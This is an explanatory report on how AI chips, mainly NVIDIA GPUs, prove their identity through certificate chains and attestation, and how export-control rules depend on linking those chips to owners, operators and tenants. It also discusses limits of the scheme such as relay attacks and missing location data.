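# Hardware Attestation and Ownership Verification for AI Accelerators

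## The parties connected with an AI chip, and the questions asked about them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. The best-known kind is the data-centre graphics processing unit, or GPU. An AI chip can hold a secret key and a matching certificate from its manufacturer. In hardware attestation, the chip uses these to prove over a network which individual chip it is. Ownership verification means finding out which company has legal title to the chip, mostly from contracts, loan documents and company registers. Governments that regulate AI hardware tend to need both, and usually also want to know who runs the machine and who uses it.

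### Why governments ask

Chips are easier to control than the other things that go into an AI system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties of compute, the processing power that goes into AI models. Compute is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, excludable because a state can license the sale of advanced chips, and quantifiable because engineers can count the operations. A dataset or finished model, by contrast, is a file that anyone who has it can copy. There are also few plants able to make advanced AI chips, fewer than two dozen worldwide according to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk.

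Export controls are the most developed use of this lever. The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of corporate control) has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the reason is that models trained on such chips could help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The Bureau's recent documents call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI", as an executive order requires.

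Reporting duties are a second reason to ask about chips, and they fall on different companies. The EU AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The model's developer must meet these obligations, whoever owns the hardware. A US executive order of October 2023 put duties on developers and on cloud providers with very large clusters, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari notes that all such schemes rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

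Researchers have proposed a treaty on chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and registries that list individual chips and the parties and places connected with each. These proposals are still concepts or in early talks. Treaties would face the same difficulty as export controls. Ansari points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check how a chip is used after its sale, notice its diversion through a third country and prevent access to it through the cloud, but the controls themselves don't provide any of these abilities.

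### A hypothetical server and its parties

A single chip can have many companies connected with it, which is part of the difficulty. In a hypothetical case, a leasing company borrows money to buy a server with eight GPUs and pledges the server to a bank as security for the loan. It leases the server to a cloud company, which runs it in a building owned by a third company. The cloud company rents the computing power of all eight GPUs to an AI developer whose parent company is abroad.

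| Party | In the hypothetical case | What it has or does |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | GPU company | Sells the chip under its name and signs the chip's certificate |
| Server maker | Hardware company | Installs the eight GPUs in one machine and sells the machine |
| Title-holder | Leasing company | Owns the server in law |
| Lender | Bank | Has a claim on the server until the leasing company repays the loan |
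| Operator | Cloud company | Runs the server and decides who may use it |
| Landlord | Property company | Supplies the space, and often the power and cooling |
| Tenant | AI developer | Rents the computing power and sends jobs to the GPUs |
| Tenant's customers | Firms that use the developer's models or pay it to train theirs | Receive the results of the computation |
| Ultimate parent | Foreign company at the top of the developer's group; each of the other companies may have one too | Controls the party below it, directly or through subsidiaries |

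The word "manufacturer" is ambiguous because companies such as Nvidia design their chips and pay a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to fabricate them. For attestation, the company that matters is the one that signs the certificate.

### What turns on each party

Export law applies to the GPU company and the server maker as sellers. The controls cover both advanced chips and the servers that contain them, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so a server maker cannot leave compliance to its supplier. The question for both companies is what they know about the product's destination and eventual use. Sellers have begun to pass part of the work of establishing this to their customers. In November 2026 NVIDIA announced closer oversight of how customers buy, deploy and access its technology. It will require cloud companies outside the United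 States that specialise in renting GPUs to run its software for checking the identity and location of chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

US export law distinguishes the buyer of an item from its recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the purchaser as the person abroad who enters into the transaction to buy an item for delivery to the "ultimate consignee", and adds that in most cases the purchaser is not a bank. Definitions printed alongside the Code of Federal Regulations' *General instructions for license applications* (2011) describe the ultimate consignee as the principal party abroad that receives the goods, and the end-user as the person abroad that receives and ultimately uses them. In the hypothetical case, the leasing company would be the purchaser and the cloud company would most naturally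 be the ultimate consignee. The AI developer is harder to classify because it uses the chips but does not receive them.

This gap had practical consequences. By the mid-2020s, US rules barred Chinese-headquartered firms from buying top-end AI chips, but renting the same hardware from data centres in other countries seemed to be legal (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The Bureau extended the licence requirement to large-scale rentals of this kind in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

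Ownership matters under the Bureau of Industry and Security rule, but the wording leaves room for argument about whose ownership counts. The preamble says that if a data centre abroad later begins serving restricted companies, the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must obtain a licence. The leasing company owns the server, the property company owns the building and the cloud company operates the machines, so the phrase could apply to any of the three. WilmerHale read the duty as covering anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it.

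Legal ownership also matters for registries. The Asterisk essay proposed a list of each chip's owner, updated whenever the chip changes hands. A cloud company that leases a server from its owner possesses the server but doesn't own it, so whoever keeps the list would have to decide whether to record changes in possession or in ownership.

The bank does not run the server or send jobs to it, and its role normally needs no attention. If the leasing company defaults, however, the bank may be able to take the server and sell it, possibly to a buyer in another country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore warns firms that finance, own, operate or supply data centre hardware that the November rule may affect their customer relationships.

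Most of the practical duties fall on the operator, because it decides who gets access. The cloud company in the example neither made nor imported the GPUs, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a change from a permitted use to a restricted one can require a licence even if the company in possession took no part in the original sale. The operator is also the natural party to carry out "know your customer" checks, which banks have long done. In the version Ansari describes for compute, the provider establishes the customer's identity, beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), key personnel and stated purpose.

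The landlord knows which racks are in its building and roughly how much power they draw, but may know nothing about the jobs running on them. Questions of location and physical inspection depend on the landlord, since an inspector needs someone to let them in. The landlord may also have reporting duties. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). "Data centre" could mean the property company, which has the electricity meter, or the cloud company, which is more likely to have the import papers.

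For the tenant, the questions are what it does with the computing power and where it is based. An AI developer that trains a model above the EU threshold and places it on the European market must meet the obligations itself. Under the US rule, the tenant's headquarters and the parties behind it both matter. An acceptable tenant may still train models for a company that is not acceptable, which is why Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that suppliers and operators may need to identify their customers' customers. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) likewise distinguishes the contractual customer from whoever ultimately benefits from the computing.

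A company's ultimate parent can make the company either restricted or exempt. If the developer's foreign parent has its headquarters in China, the developer counts as a restricted customer wherever it is incorporated. In five countries where the November rule introduces new licence requirements, a recipient whose ultimate parent is in the United States is exempt if the supplier files the required reports.

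Corporate control can be judged by shares of ownership as well as by the location of headquarters. The Entity List is a US list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued a rule extending the restrictions on listed companies to any firm in which they together own at least 50 percent, so two listed shareholders with 30 and 25 percent would be enough. The bureau then suspended the rule until 9 November 2026. "Who owns it?" can therefore refer to the chip or to the company that holds it, and the evidence for each is in different files.

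### Keys, signatures and certificates

A chip's proof about itself need not name any of these companies. The proof uses public-key cryptography. With RSA, an older signature scheme, the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand if the numbers are far smaller than a real system would allow.

One GPU in the hypothetical server has a key pair. The private key is 7 and stays inside the chip. The public key is 33 and 3, and anyone may know it. Whoever wants to check the chip, called the verifier, sends it a number, say 4. The chip raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and sends back the remainder, 16, as its digital signature. The verifier raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the number it sent. If someone had changed the 4 to a 5 on the way, the results would not match.

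The two exponents, 3 and 7, undo each other because the key's maker chose them so that their product, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. The 20 comes from the factors of 33, which are 3 and 11, as (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). To work out the private key from the public one, a forger has to factor 33. That is easy, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody has a practical way to factor on existing computers. Newer schemes use different mathematics but still pair a private key with a public one. To sign a long message, a device first reduces it to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the message changes, and then signs the hash.

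A correct answer shows that whoever replied had access to the private key, but not that the key belongs to a GPU, since anyone with a laptop can create a key pair. To link the key to a GPU, the manufacturer signs a certificate, which is a short statement such as "the public key (33, 3) belongs to the GPU with serial number 0001". The verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, in the same way as before. An organization that signs certificates is called a certificate authority, and here the manufacturer acts as its own.

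Manufacturers do not want to use their most valuable key, the root key, for every chip that leaves the factory, so they use a chain of certificates. The closely guarded root key signs a certificate for a factory key, and the factory key signs a certificate for each GPU. The verifier needs only the root public key in advance. It uses that key to check the factory's certificate, the factory's public key to check the GPU's certificate, and the GPU's public key to check the GPU's reply to the number 4, which the verifier sent as a challenge. If any signature is invalid, verification fails. Verification also depends on the manufacturer having truthfully recorded which key went into which chip.

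In attestation, a device signs a report about its identity and the state of its firmware (its built-in software) and sends the report to a verifier along with its certificate. The verifier checks the signatures, compares the report with a policy and decides whether the device passes.

The Trusted Computing Group is an industry body that writes many of the relevant standards. Its *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) adds that the attestation result must decide whether the device receives some privilege, because a log provides no protection if nobody reads it. The policies it describes for cloud companies also cover whether a device passed correctly through the supply chain and whether it is in the expected data centre. Cloud companies can answer these questions because they control their suppliers and buildings, so some of the evidence comes from their own records.

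### Four questions

The basic questions about an AI chip are which chip it is, who owns it, who operates it and who uses it. The 2023 essay in Asterisk lists who owns advanced chips, what the chips are doing and whether they are in places that enforce the rules. It includes no separate question about the operator, although it notes that the data centre and the AI company are almost always different firms.

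For the hypothetical server, attestation can identify the chips by eight public keys and eight serial numbers. A bill of sale, read together with the lease and the bank's loan agreement, proves that the leasing company is the owner. The cloud company runs the server, as its control over accounts and jobs would show. The user may be the developer that pays the rent, the developer's customers, or the parent company abroad, depending on how far the person asking wants to look.

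The answers can change independently. Suppose the leasing company sells the server to a competitor, and the next day the developer ends its rental and another tenant starts renting the server. The eight GPUs still sign their reports with the same keys, and the reports still pass. If a GPU then fails and the cloud company replaces it, the verifier will see a new key and serial number, although the operator and tenant have not changed.

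## How a chip receives its identity and proves it

A GPU's manufacturer gives it a key and serial number before selling it, so a replacement GPU brings new ones to the server. NVIDIA's method is the best-documented example, although much of the documentation comes from outside the company. Because NVIDIA keeps its GPU design proprietary, Gu, Stephen and colleagues reconstructed it from patents, talks, driver code and their own experiments in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). They studied the H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Where they could not see inside the chip, they speculated and said so.

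NVIDIA's GPU attestation grew out of confidential computing, according to Nertney and Gilson (2026), who are engineers at the company. Confidential computing lets a tenant run a job on rented hardware while preventing the operator's staff from reading the data or altering the code. The tenant is the verifier and distrusts the operator. An export-control inspector who wanted to identify a chip would be using a system built for tenants.

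### The secret in the silicon

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into fuses on the GPU. Fuses are tiny circuit elements that the factory can set only once, so the key stays the same when the owner, firmware or operating system changes. According to NVIDIA's patents, only one small processor on the GPU, the Secure Processor, can access the key. However, an NVIDIA presentation suggests that a different processor, the Foundation Security Processor, produces the attestation reports. Gu and colleagues could not resolve this discrepancy, but it doesn't affect a verifier, which sees only the signed report.

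A factory can load a key into fuses in two ways. Its equipment can generate the key and write it into the chip, so a copy exists outside the chip, if only briefly. Alternatively, the chip can generate the key itself and release only the public half. The published description of the GPU fits either method, so the claim that nobody else has the key depends partly on trust in the factory.

The private key and the manufacturer's certificate make up the device credential. Gu and colleagues describe a chain of five certificates on the H100.

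| Certificate | Key that signs it | Where it comes from during a check |
|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's root key (it signs its own certificate) | The verifier's own copy |
| Model | Root key | GPU driver |
| Provisioner | Model key | GPU driver |
| Device identity | Provisioner key | The GPU |
| Attestation | The GPU's own fused identity key | The GPU |

The device identity certificate identifies an individual GPU. The provisioner, the authority one level above, signs each GPU's certificate.

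The most detailed public account of that signing level is NVIDIA (2026), which describes the certificates in a different product, the switch tray of NVIDIA's rack systems. The tray holds the chips that connect GPUs to one another. The GPU's levels may differ from the tray's. In the tray, a root authority (L1) signs for an intermediate authority (L2) at NVIDIA's headquarters, which signs for "provisioning facility" authorities (L3). Each manufacturing facility has several L3 authorities, which certify the devices directly. The device's own attestation key (L4) is in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip.

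For the newer Vera Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four L3 certificates for the switch tray, with names ending in ICA01, ICA02, ICA10 and ICA17. The names don't include a town or factory. An outsider could tell that two trays got their identities from the same authority, but would probably need NVIDIA's help to find out where that authority was.

Separate authorities also limit the damage if someone copies a signing key. NVIDIA could revoke the certificate of the affected L3 authority and leave the others in place, although legitimate devices certified by that authority would then fail their checks too. The intermediate certificate can help trace a device to the place where it got its identity. The device gets its identity before it is first sold, so the certificate gives no information about who bought it.

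### Keys that depend on the firmware

A fused key identifies the chip but gives no information about the firmware running on it. The usual remedy is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group. DICE gives the chip additional keys that change whenever the firmware changes.

When the chip powers on, it first runs a small program that nobody can alter after manufacture. This program computes a hash of the first piece of changeable firmware and mixes the hash with a secret unique to the device. The result is a new secret for that firmware. The program then locks away the device secret until the next restart and hands over to the firmware, which does the same for the next piece:

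- secret 1 = F(device secret, hash of firmware 1)
- secret 2 = F(secret 1, hash of firmware 2)

F is a one-way function, so firmware that knows secret 1 cannot work back to the device secret. Suppose, as a toy version, that F adds its two inputs, squares the sum and keeps the remainder after division by 97. With a device secret of 20 and a firmware hash of 31, secret 1 is 79. If the second firmware has a hash of 45, secret 2 is 50. Now an attacker changes the first firmware and its hash becomes 32. Secret 1 changes to 85 and secret 2 to 22, even though the second firmware is the same as before. (Real functions are far harder to reverse than this one.)

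The chip makes a key pair from each secret, so altered firmware gets a different private key from the one the good firmware had. The certificate for the new key contains the hash of the altered firmware, which lets a verifier notice the change and reject the device.

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows how this works in the ConnectX-9 network card, a finished product but again not a GPU. The card has six levels of certificate. The first three come with the device's software image, and the factory adds the fourth and stores it in write-protected memory. The card creates the last two each time it starts. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the sixth contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The key for the sixth certificate signs the card's reports. Customers can add their own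 certificate chains in other slots.

The GPU follows a similar pattern. A fixed boot program on the H100 loads and authenticates the first firmware, and the chip measures certain security fuses. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of firmware or configuration that can be compared with a known good value. The GPU derives its attestation key from these measurements and signs that key's certificate with its fused identity key. The chain of five certificates therefore ends with two from the GPU itself.

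During secure boot, which runs alongside this process, each processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the next one's firmware before letting it run. The sequence goes from the Foundation Security Processor to the GPU System Processor and then to the Secure Processor. On some boards, an external security controller made by Microchip comes first. The Secure Processor's startup is hidden inside the chip, so Gu and colleagues could only guess that it works like the others.

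Everything here assumes that the starting point, called the root of trust, behaves correctly. NVIDIA's is on the GPU die, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes its use in verifying both the fused key and the firmware. Secure boot blocks firmware that NVIDIA never signed, but an old version with a known security hole still has a valid signature, so a verifier needs the measurements to exclude it.

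### The challenge and the reply

The verifier and the GPU need a shared message protocol, and NVIDIA uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for requesting certificates and signed measurements from a component. On the H100, the driver sends the requests from the server's CPU, and the GPU System Processor answers them. Gu and colleagues describe most of the message sequence, and a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, adds the first step.

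1. The verifier generates a nonce, a fresh random number that prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. It plays the part of the number 4 in the earlier RSA example, but is 32 bytes long.
2. The verifier collects the certificate chain. It discards the root certificate that came from the driver and substitutes its own copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false root and a whole false chain beneath it.
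3. It checks each signature in the chain and asks NVIDIA whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
4. The GPU returns a signed report with the nonce and 64 measurement records. The verifier checks the signature against the attestation certificate.
5. The verifier reads the firmware and driver versions from the report and downloads the matching reference integrity manifests, or RIMs. These are NVIDIA's signed lists of good values, and they have a certificate chain of their own to check.
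6. It compares the GPU's measurements with the lists. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in an expected state.

Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that in confidential computing, the tenant's programs can start only after attestation succeeds. SPDM also lets the driver and the GPU agree on a shared encryption key.

The verifier checks for revocation through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which it names a certificate and the service replies with the certificate's current status. A verifier that skipped this check could go on accepting a stolen key for decades, because a GPU's credential appears to last as long as the chip does unless NVIDIA revokes it. Intel (2026) runs its own attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, and publishes a sample result for two NVIDIA GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper. In that result, the GPUs' certificate chains expire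 on 31 December 9999, the conventional date for a certificate with no planned end. The certificates behind the reference values, by contrast, expire in late 2027.

NVIDIA produces reference values when it builds each version of the video BIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board, and a legitimate change to the hardware can make them out of date. For example, some Hopper GPUs can repair a faulty memory channel, which alters the measurements. NVIDIA warns that drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognise this change, so a healthy GPU can fail attestation. A failed attestation therefore does not prove that the operator tampered with the GPU.

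A passing result can also cover less than it appears to. A user on the developer forum reported that the "driver" measurements still matched after they compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver. The reply was that these measurements cover the video BIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself. To check the driver, the tenant needs separate evidence from the CPU.

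Verifiers can do the comparison themselves or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result listing, for example, the overall outcome and the status of each certificate. Intel's service checks CPU evidence itself, forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service and includes NVIDIA's result in its own. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no result. Intel also offers a local verifier that avoids this call but still gets its reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA, so a second company can repeat the comparison, but only against data from the manufacturer.

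### Which NVIDIA GPUs support attestation

NVIDIA has authenticated the firmware on its data-centre GPUs since the Volta generation (2017). It says it added the on-die root of trust and attested boot only with Hopper. An A100, from the Ampere generation between the two, can reject corrupted firmware but cannot take part in the exchange above.

| Generation | Example | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere and earlier | A100 | No attested boot |
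| Hopper | H100 | In confidential mode, for one GPU or for a server of eight |
| Blackwell | B200 | In confidential mode, for up to eight GPUs; also through NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring service |
| Vera Rubin | Vera Rubin NVL72 | In confidential mode across a rack; also through the fleet-monitoring service |

For a single GPU, the procedure is the same on Blackwell as on Hopper. With several GPUs, Blackwell encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs as well as traffic between the GPUs, while a Hopper server in the eight-GPU mode encrypts only the traffic between the CPU and the GPUs.

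The fleet-monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, checks GPUs that are not in confidential mode, but NVIDIA supports Hopper in this service only for monitoring, not for attestation. An operator with H100s can therefore use attestation only in confidential mode, which requires a server with an Intel CPU that has Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or an AMD CPU that has Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). These features isolate a tenant's virtual machine from the operator. An operator with older CPUs may be unable to use attestation even if its GPUs support it.

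Consumer cards are another gap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's mechanism requires data-centre parts, so it doesn't help an ordinary tenant on a consumer Blackwell card. The paper proposes recognising such cards by small differences in their memory timing, which needs no manufacturer's key. NVIDIA has, however, extended confidential mode beyond big accelerators to the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a professional graphics card for servers.

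### Other manufacturers' accelerators

NVIDIA introduced the first commercial GPU with confidential computing, and its system is specific to its own chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that many chip makers have developed their own ways of proving authenticity. For a verifier, the main difference between manufacturers is whose root certificate it must trust. An AMD chip with a valid certificate would fail a check against NVIDIA's root, even if both companies fully followed DICE and SPDM.

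AMD and Intel take part in NVIDIA's system as CPU makers. AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX let a CPU produce evidence about the virtual machine that controls the GPU. These features don't indicate how AMD provisions keys in its Instinct accelerators or how Intel does so in its Gaudi line. To accept attestations from either accelerator line, a verifier would need the company's root certificate, a revocation service, reference values for each firmware version and an explanation of how the keys get into the chips.

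Common standards reduce the work but do not eliminate it. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network processor, follows an early draft of the Trusted Computing Group's specification. It stores its firmware hash in a field that NVIDIA acknowledges is technically reserved for something else, so software that reads DICE certificates needs a special case for BlueField-3. Nertney and Gilson list inconsistent implementations across the industry among the problems they have encountered.

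Google designs its Tensor Processing Units and runs most of them in its own data centres, where customers rent them. For those chips, Google is the manufacturer, owner and operator. A tenant who asked for proof of a chip's identity would therefore get a certificate from the company that runs the machine, whereas an H100's certificate comes from Nvidia, which usually doesn't run the machine.

Huawei's Ascend chips are neural processing units (NPUs). Gu and colleagues cite academic work on confidential computing for NPUs and say that researchers can generally modify this hardware more freely than GPUs. However, a research design does not show what a manufacturer builds into its products, and a verifier abroad would also have to decide whether to accept a root certificate that Huawei controls.

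### Many devices in one rack

The hypothetical server has eight GPUs to check. Intel's service accepts up to eight NVIDIA GPUs per request and returns an overall pass or fail, with details for each GPU. An NVL72 rack, one of NVIDIA's largest systems, has 72 GPUs and would need nine such requests. It also contains CPUs, switches and management controllers with their own firmware.

A single switch tray in the Blackwell-generation GB200 NVL rack produces several pieces of signed evidence. NVIDIA lists five components in the tray that answer SPDM requests: a management controller, a CPU, a programmable chip and two switches. Each has a separate security chip, called an external root of trust, that holds its key and signs its measurements. The keys chain to an NVIDIA root, and NVIDIA does not support attestation certificates from other issuers on these components. The tray's TPM signs another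 report, which covers the operating system's boot software.

An outside verifier contacts the five components indirectly. It can send its request to the management controller, a small computer for remote administration, which collects the signed measurements and passes them on. The controller could withhold another component's report but cannot forge one, because it lacks that component's private key. The controller cannot provide the TPM's report, but the tray's operating system can supply all six signed reports over a separate network connection.

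The nonce is optional in the command that requests measurements through the tray's operating system. If the verifier omits it, the management controller generates one. The reports will still have valid signatures, but the verifier cannot be sure they are new because it did not choose the nonce.

Six valid reports from a tray, or 72 from a rack, also do not show that the devices belong together. Suppose the cloud company in the example secretly sells one of its eight GPUs and fits a small device in the empty slot. Whenever a challenge arrives, the device forwards it over the network to the GPU at its new location and sends back the reply. The reply still has a fresh nonce, a correct signature and a certificate chain that ends at NVIDIA's root. This is a relay attack. In a substitution attack, a genuine component from another machine replaces the one the verifier means to check.

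A relay is harder to maintain during a confidential job, because the driver encrypts the tenant's data with keys it has agreed on with the GPU. The relay would have to carry all that data to the distant GPU and back, probably with a noticeable delay. An inspector who only asks for a signed report doesn't get this protection. Nertney and Gilson want to attest a Vera Rubin rack as one system, and they list binding separate components into trusted groups as one of the problems the industry still has to solve.

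## What a valid attestation establishes and what it leaves open

Even for a single GPU with no relay involved, a "pass" summarises several dozen separate findings, called "claims". NVIDIA writes them as an Entity Attestation Token, a 2025 internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). According to the IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, a claim can come from the device, from the verifier's own checks or from a database the verifier consulted.

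### The fields of a result

In version 3.0 of its GPU claims, NVIDIA lists 6 entries for the result as a whole and 31 for each GPU. Most record steps in the check, such as whether the verifier downloaded the reference values. The table below covers the entries that matter most for identifying a GPU and judging its state, with values from Intel's published sample result.

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
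|---|---|---|
| Hardware model (hwmodel) | GB100 | The type of GPU |
| Universal entity ID (ueid) | A 48-digit number | The individual GPU |
| Firmware maker (oemid) | 5703 | The manufacturer, as a number |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | The driver release whose reference values apply |
| Video BIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | The firmware release on the GPU board |
| Secure boot (secboot) | true | Secure boot is on |
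| Debug status (dbgstat) | disabled | The debugging facilities are off |
| Measurement result (measres) | success | The measurements match the reference values |
| Nonce match | true | The GPU's report contains the verifier's nonce |
| Certificate status | valid, "good" | The chain is valid and NVIDIA has not revoked it |

NVIDIA describes the oemid as the number of the firmware manufacturer, while the IETF standard defines it as that of the hardware manufacturer. For an NVIDIA GPU both are NVIDIA, and there is no field for the server maker. The IETF standard defines five levels for the debug entry, of which NVIDIA uses two. Plain "disabled" means that debugging is off now, but someone may have used it earlier or might be able to turn it on again. NVIDIA's list also lacks the IETF claims for the time since the last restart and the number of restarts.

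The documentation can also lag behind the software. NVIDIA describes one check as confirming that the GPU's architecture is "either AMPERE or HOPPER", yet the two Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample pass it. Anyone writing a compliance policy from the published list should test it against real results.

The list has no field for the GPU's legal owner, operator, tenant or location. The closest it comes to location is an optional list of the GPU's connections to the switches in its system, which does not show where the system is. The IETF defines an optional location claim with latitude and longitude, but NVIDIA has not adopted it. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), attestation reports from Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing CPUs also do not show where the machine is, although they certify that the chip is genuine.

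An "operator" field would not by itself prove who operates a GPU. A GPU cannot detect who signed a contract, so NVIDIA's service would have to take the name from a customer database. The service's signature would show that NVIDIA had issued the statement, but the statement's accuracy would depend on the database. The IETF leaves such processing to each verifier's policy and expects anyone relying on a result to find out what that policy is.

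### From a signature to a chip

Concluding "this is chip X" from a valid signature takes several steps, even when the certificate contains a serial number. In what follows, K denotes the chip's key.

1. The reply contains a nonce that the verifier has just chosen at random, and K's public half confirms the signature.
2. Nobody can produce such a signature without K's private half.
3. Therefore, someone or something with access to K signed the reply after the verifier sent the nonce.
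4. NVIDIA's certificate links K to chip X.
5. NVIDIA really did put K into X, and into nothing else.
6. K has never left X.
7. Therefore, chip X signed the reply.

The verifier can check steps 1 and 4 for itself, and step 2 relies on well-studied mathematics. Steps 5 and 6 are about the history of a factory and of one chip. No message from the chip can prove them, because anyone with a copy of the key could produce equally valid messages. A revocation status of "good" doesn't prove them either, because it only means that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate, possibly because nobody has reported a problem.

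On an H100, K stands for two keys, the fused identity key and the attestation key. Steps 5 and 6 must hold for the identity key, and the attestation key must also have stayed inside the chip.

The IETF standard requires a universal entity ID to be permanent, but it sets no minimum level of defence against an attacker who tries to change one. A verifier therefore has to know about NVIDIA's fuses and factories to be confident that the identifier is permanent.

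### From a chip to a company

Each claim about a company needs evidence from outside the chip and a further premise that connects this evidence to chip X. In the table, A and B are companies.

| Claim | Evidence | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| A key with an NVIDIA certificate answered just now | Signature, nonce and certificate chain | None, if the cryptography is sound and the verifier has the right root certificate |
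| Chip X answered | The same, with X's identifier | The key never left X, and NVIDIA certified it honestly |
| X belongs to A | Bill of sale, with any later lease or loan | The papers refer to X, and A has not sold it since |
| A runs X | A's signed statement about X, or A's control of the server's accounts | A still has the machine and is not acting as a front for another company |
| B uses X | Rental contract and job records | B's job ran on X at the time in question, and B was not passing the computing power on |

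The leasing company's bill of sale for the hypothetical server might identify it by serial number, while the attestation result lists eight GPUs by their entity IDs. Both documents could be genuine and still not prove that the company owns those GPUs. Someone also has to show that the GPUs are in that server, or were when the company bought it.

Existing attestation cannot show which organisation manages a machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a way to show this for server CPUs. The organisation reads the CPU's permanent identifier from evidence that the manufacturer has signed, puts it in its own certificate and publishes the certificate. A verifier carries out the usual attestation, then checks that the identifier in the CPU's evidence matches the one in the certificate. In Sakurai's tests, this added about five milliseconds on Intel CPUs.

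Sakurai tied the certificate to the permanent identifier because attestation keys change with every security update. A GPU's attestation key also depends on its firmware, so a similar scheme for GPUs would need to use the entity ID or the fused identity key. The organisation must revoke its certificate when it sells or retires a machine. Otherwise, the identifiers will still match and the verifier will draw a false conclusion. The certificate is also only the organisation's own statement, so its reliability depends on the organisation's honesty and record-keeping.

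The premise about the tenant is harder to establish from hardware. A tenant that attests a GPU before sending it a confidential job gets good evidence about the chip that will run the job. But an inspector who is shown the result can't tell from it who the tenant was, because the tenant contributed only a random nonce. The inspector would have to ask the cloud company which customer had the GPU at that time.

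### Serial numbers, labels and repairs

The IETF compares the universal entity ID to a serial number but did not design it to be printed on a case. People who handle hardware usually work from the numbers on labels. Labels offer little protection because anyone with a printer can copy one and a technician can move one between boards.

A serial number displayed by software is only as reliable as that software. The GPU's measurements do not cover the driver, so a modified driver could return any serial number without causing attestation to fail. An attacker would need a copy of the chip's key or of one of the manufacturer's signing keys to forge a signed identifier.

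The signed identifier is useful to an inspector only if they can match it with the other numbers on file. If the bill of sale lists board numbers, the cloud company's inventory lists a software identifier called a UUID, and the attestation result lists entity IDs, somebody has to keep a table that links the three numbers for each GPU. Version 1.0 of NVIDIA's claims included both the UUID and the entity ID, but versions 2.0 and 3.0 have no UUID field. A false entry in the table would undo much of the benefit of the signature, so the best place to make the table is probably the factory, before anyone has a reason to falsify it.

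Repairs make the records harder to keep. Replacing a GPU changes one of the server's entity IDs. Replacing the main board doesn't change those IDs, but it may change the server's own number. A refurbished GPU may turn up a year later in another company's server, still with its old identifier. These events are ordinary, but each would look like a substitution or a theft in a record that treats the server and its eight GPUs as one object.

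The labels in a group result don't help link GPUs to a server. Intel's sample uses the labels "GPU-0" and "GPU-1", but these only distinguish devices within one request and would be the same if the GPUs were in different buildings.

### When a chip does not answer

Attestation gives information about a chip only when the chip responds. If it doesn't respond, the verifier cannot tell why or where the chip is. The GPU could be in storage, have failed, or have lost its network connection. The operator could also have sold it, or turned off confidential mode on a model that requires that mode for attestation.

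Gu and colleagues explain that the threat model of NVIDIA's H100 (the attacks its design is meant to resist) generally treats physical removal of the GPU as denial of service, which is out of scope. That makes sense for a tenant, who loses access but no secrets, but an export-control inspector is mainly looking for missing GPUs.

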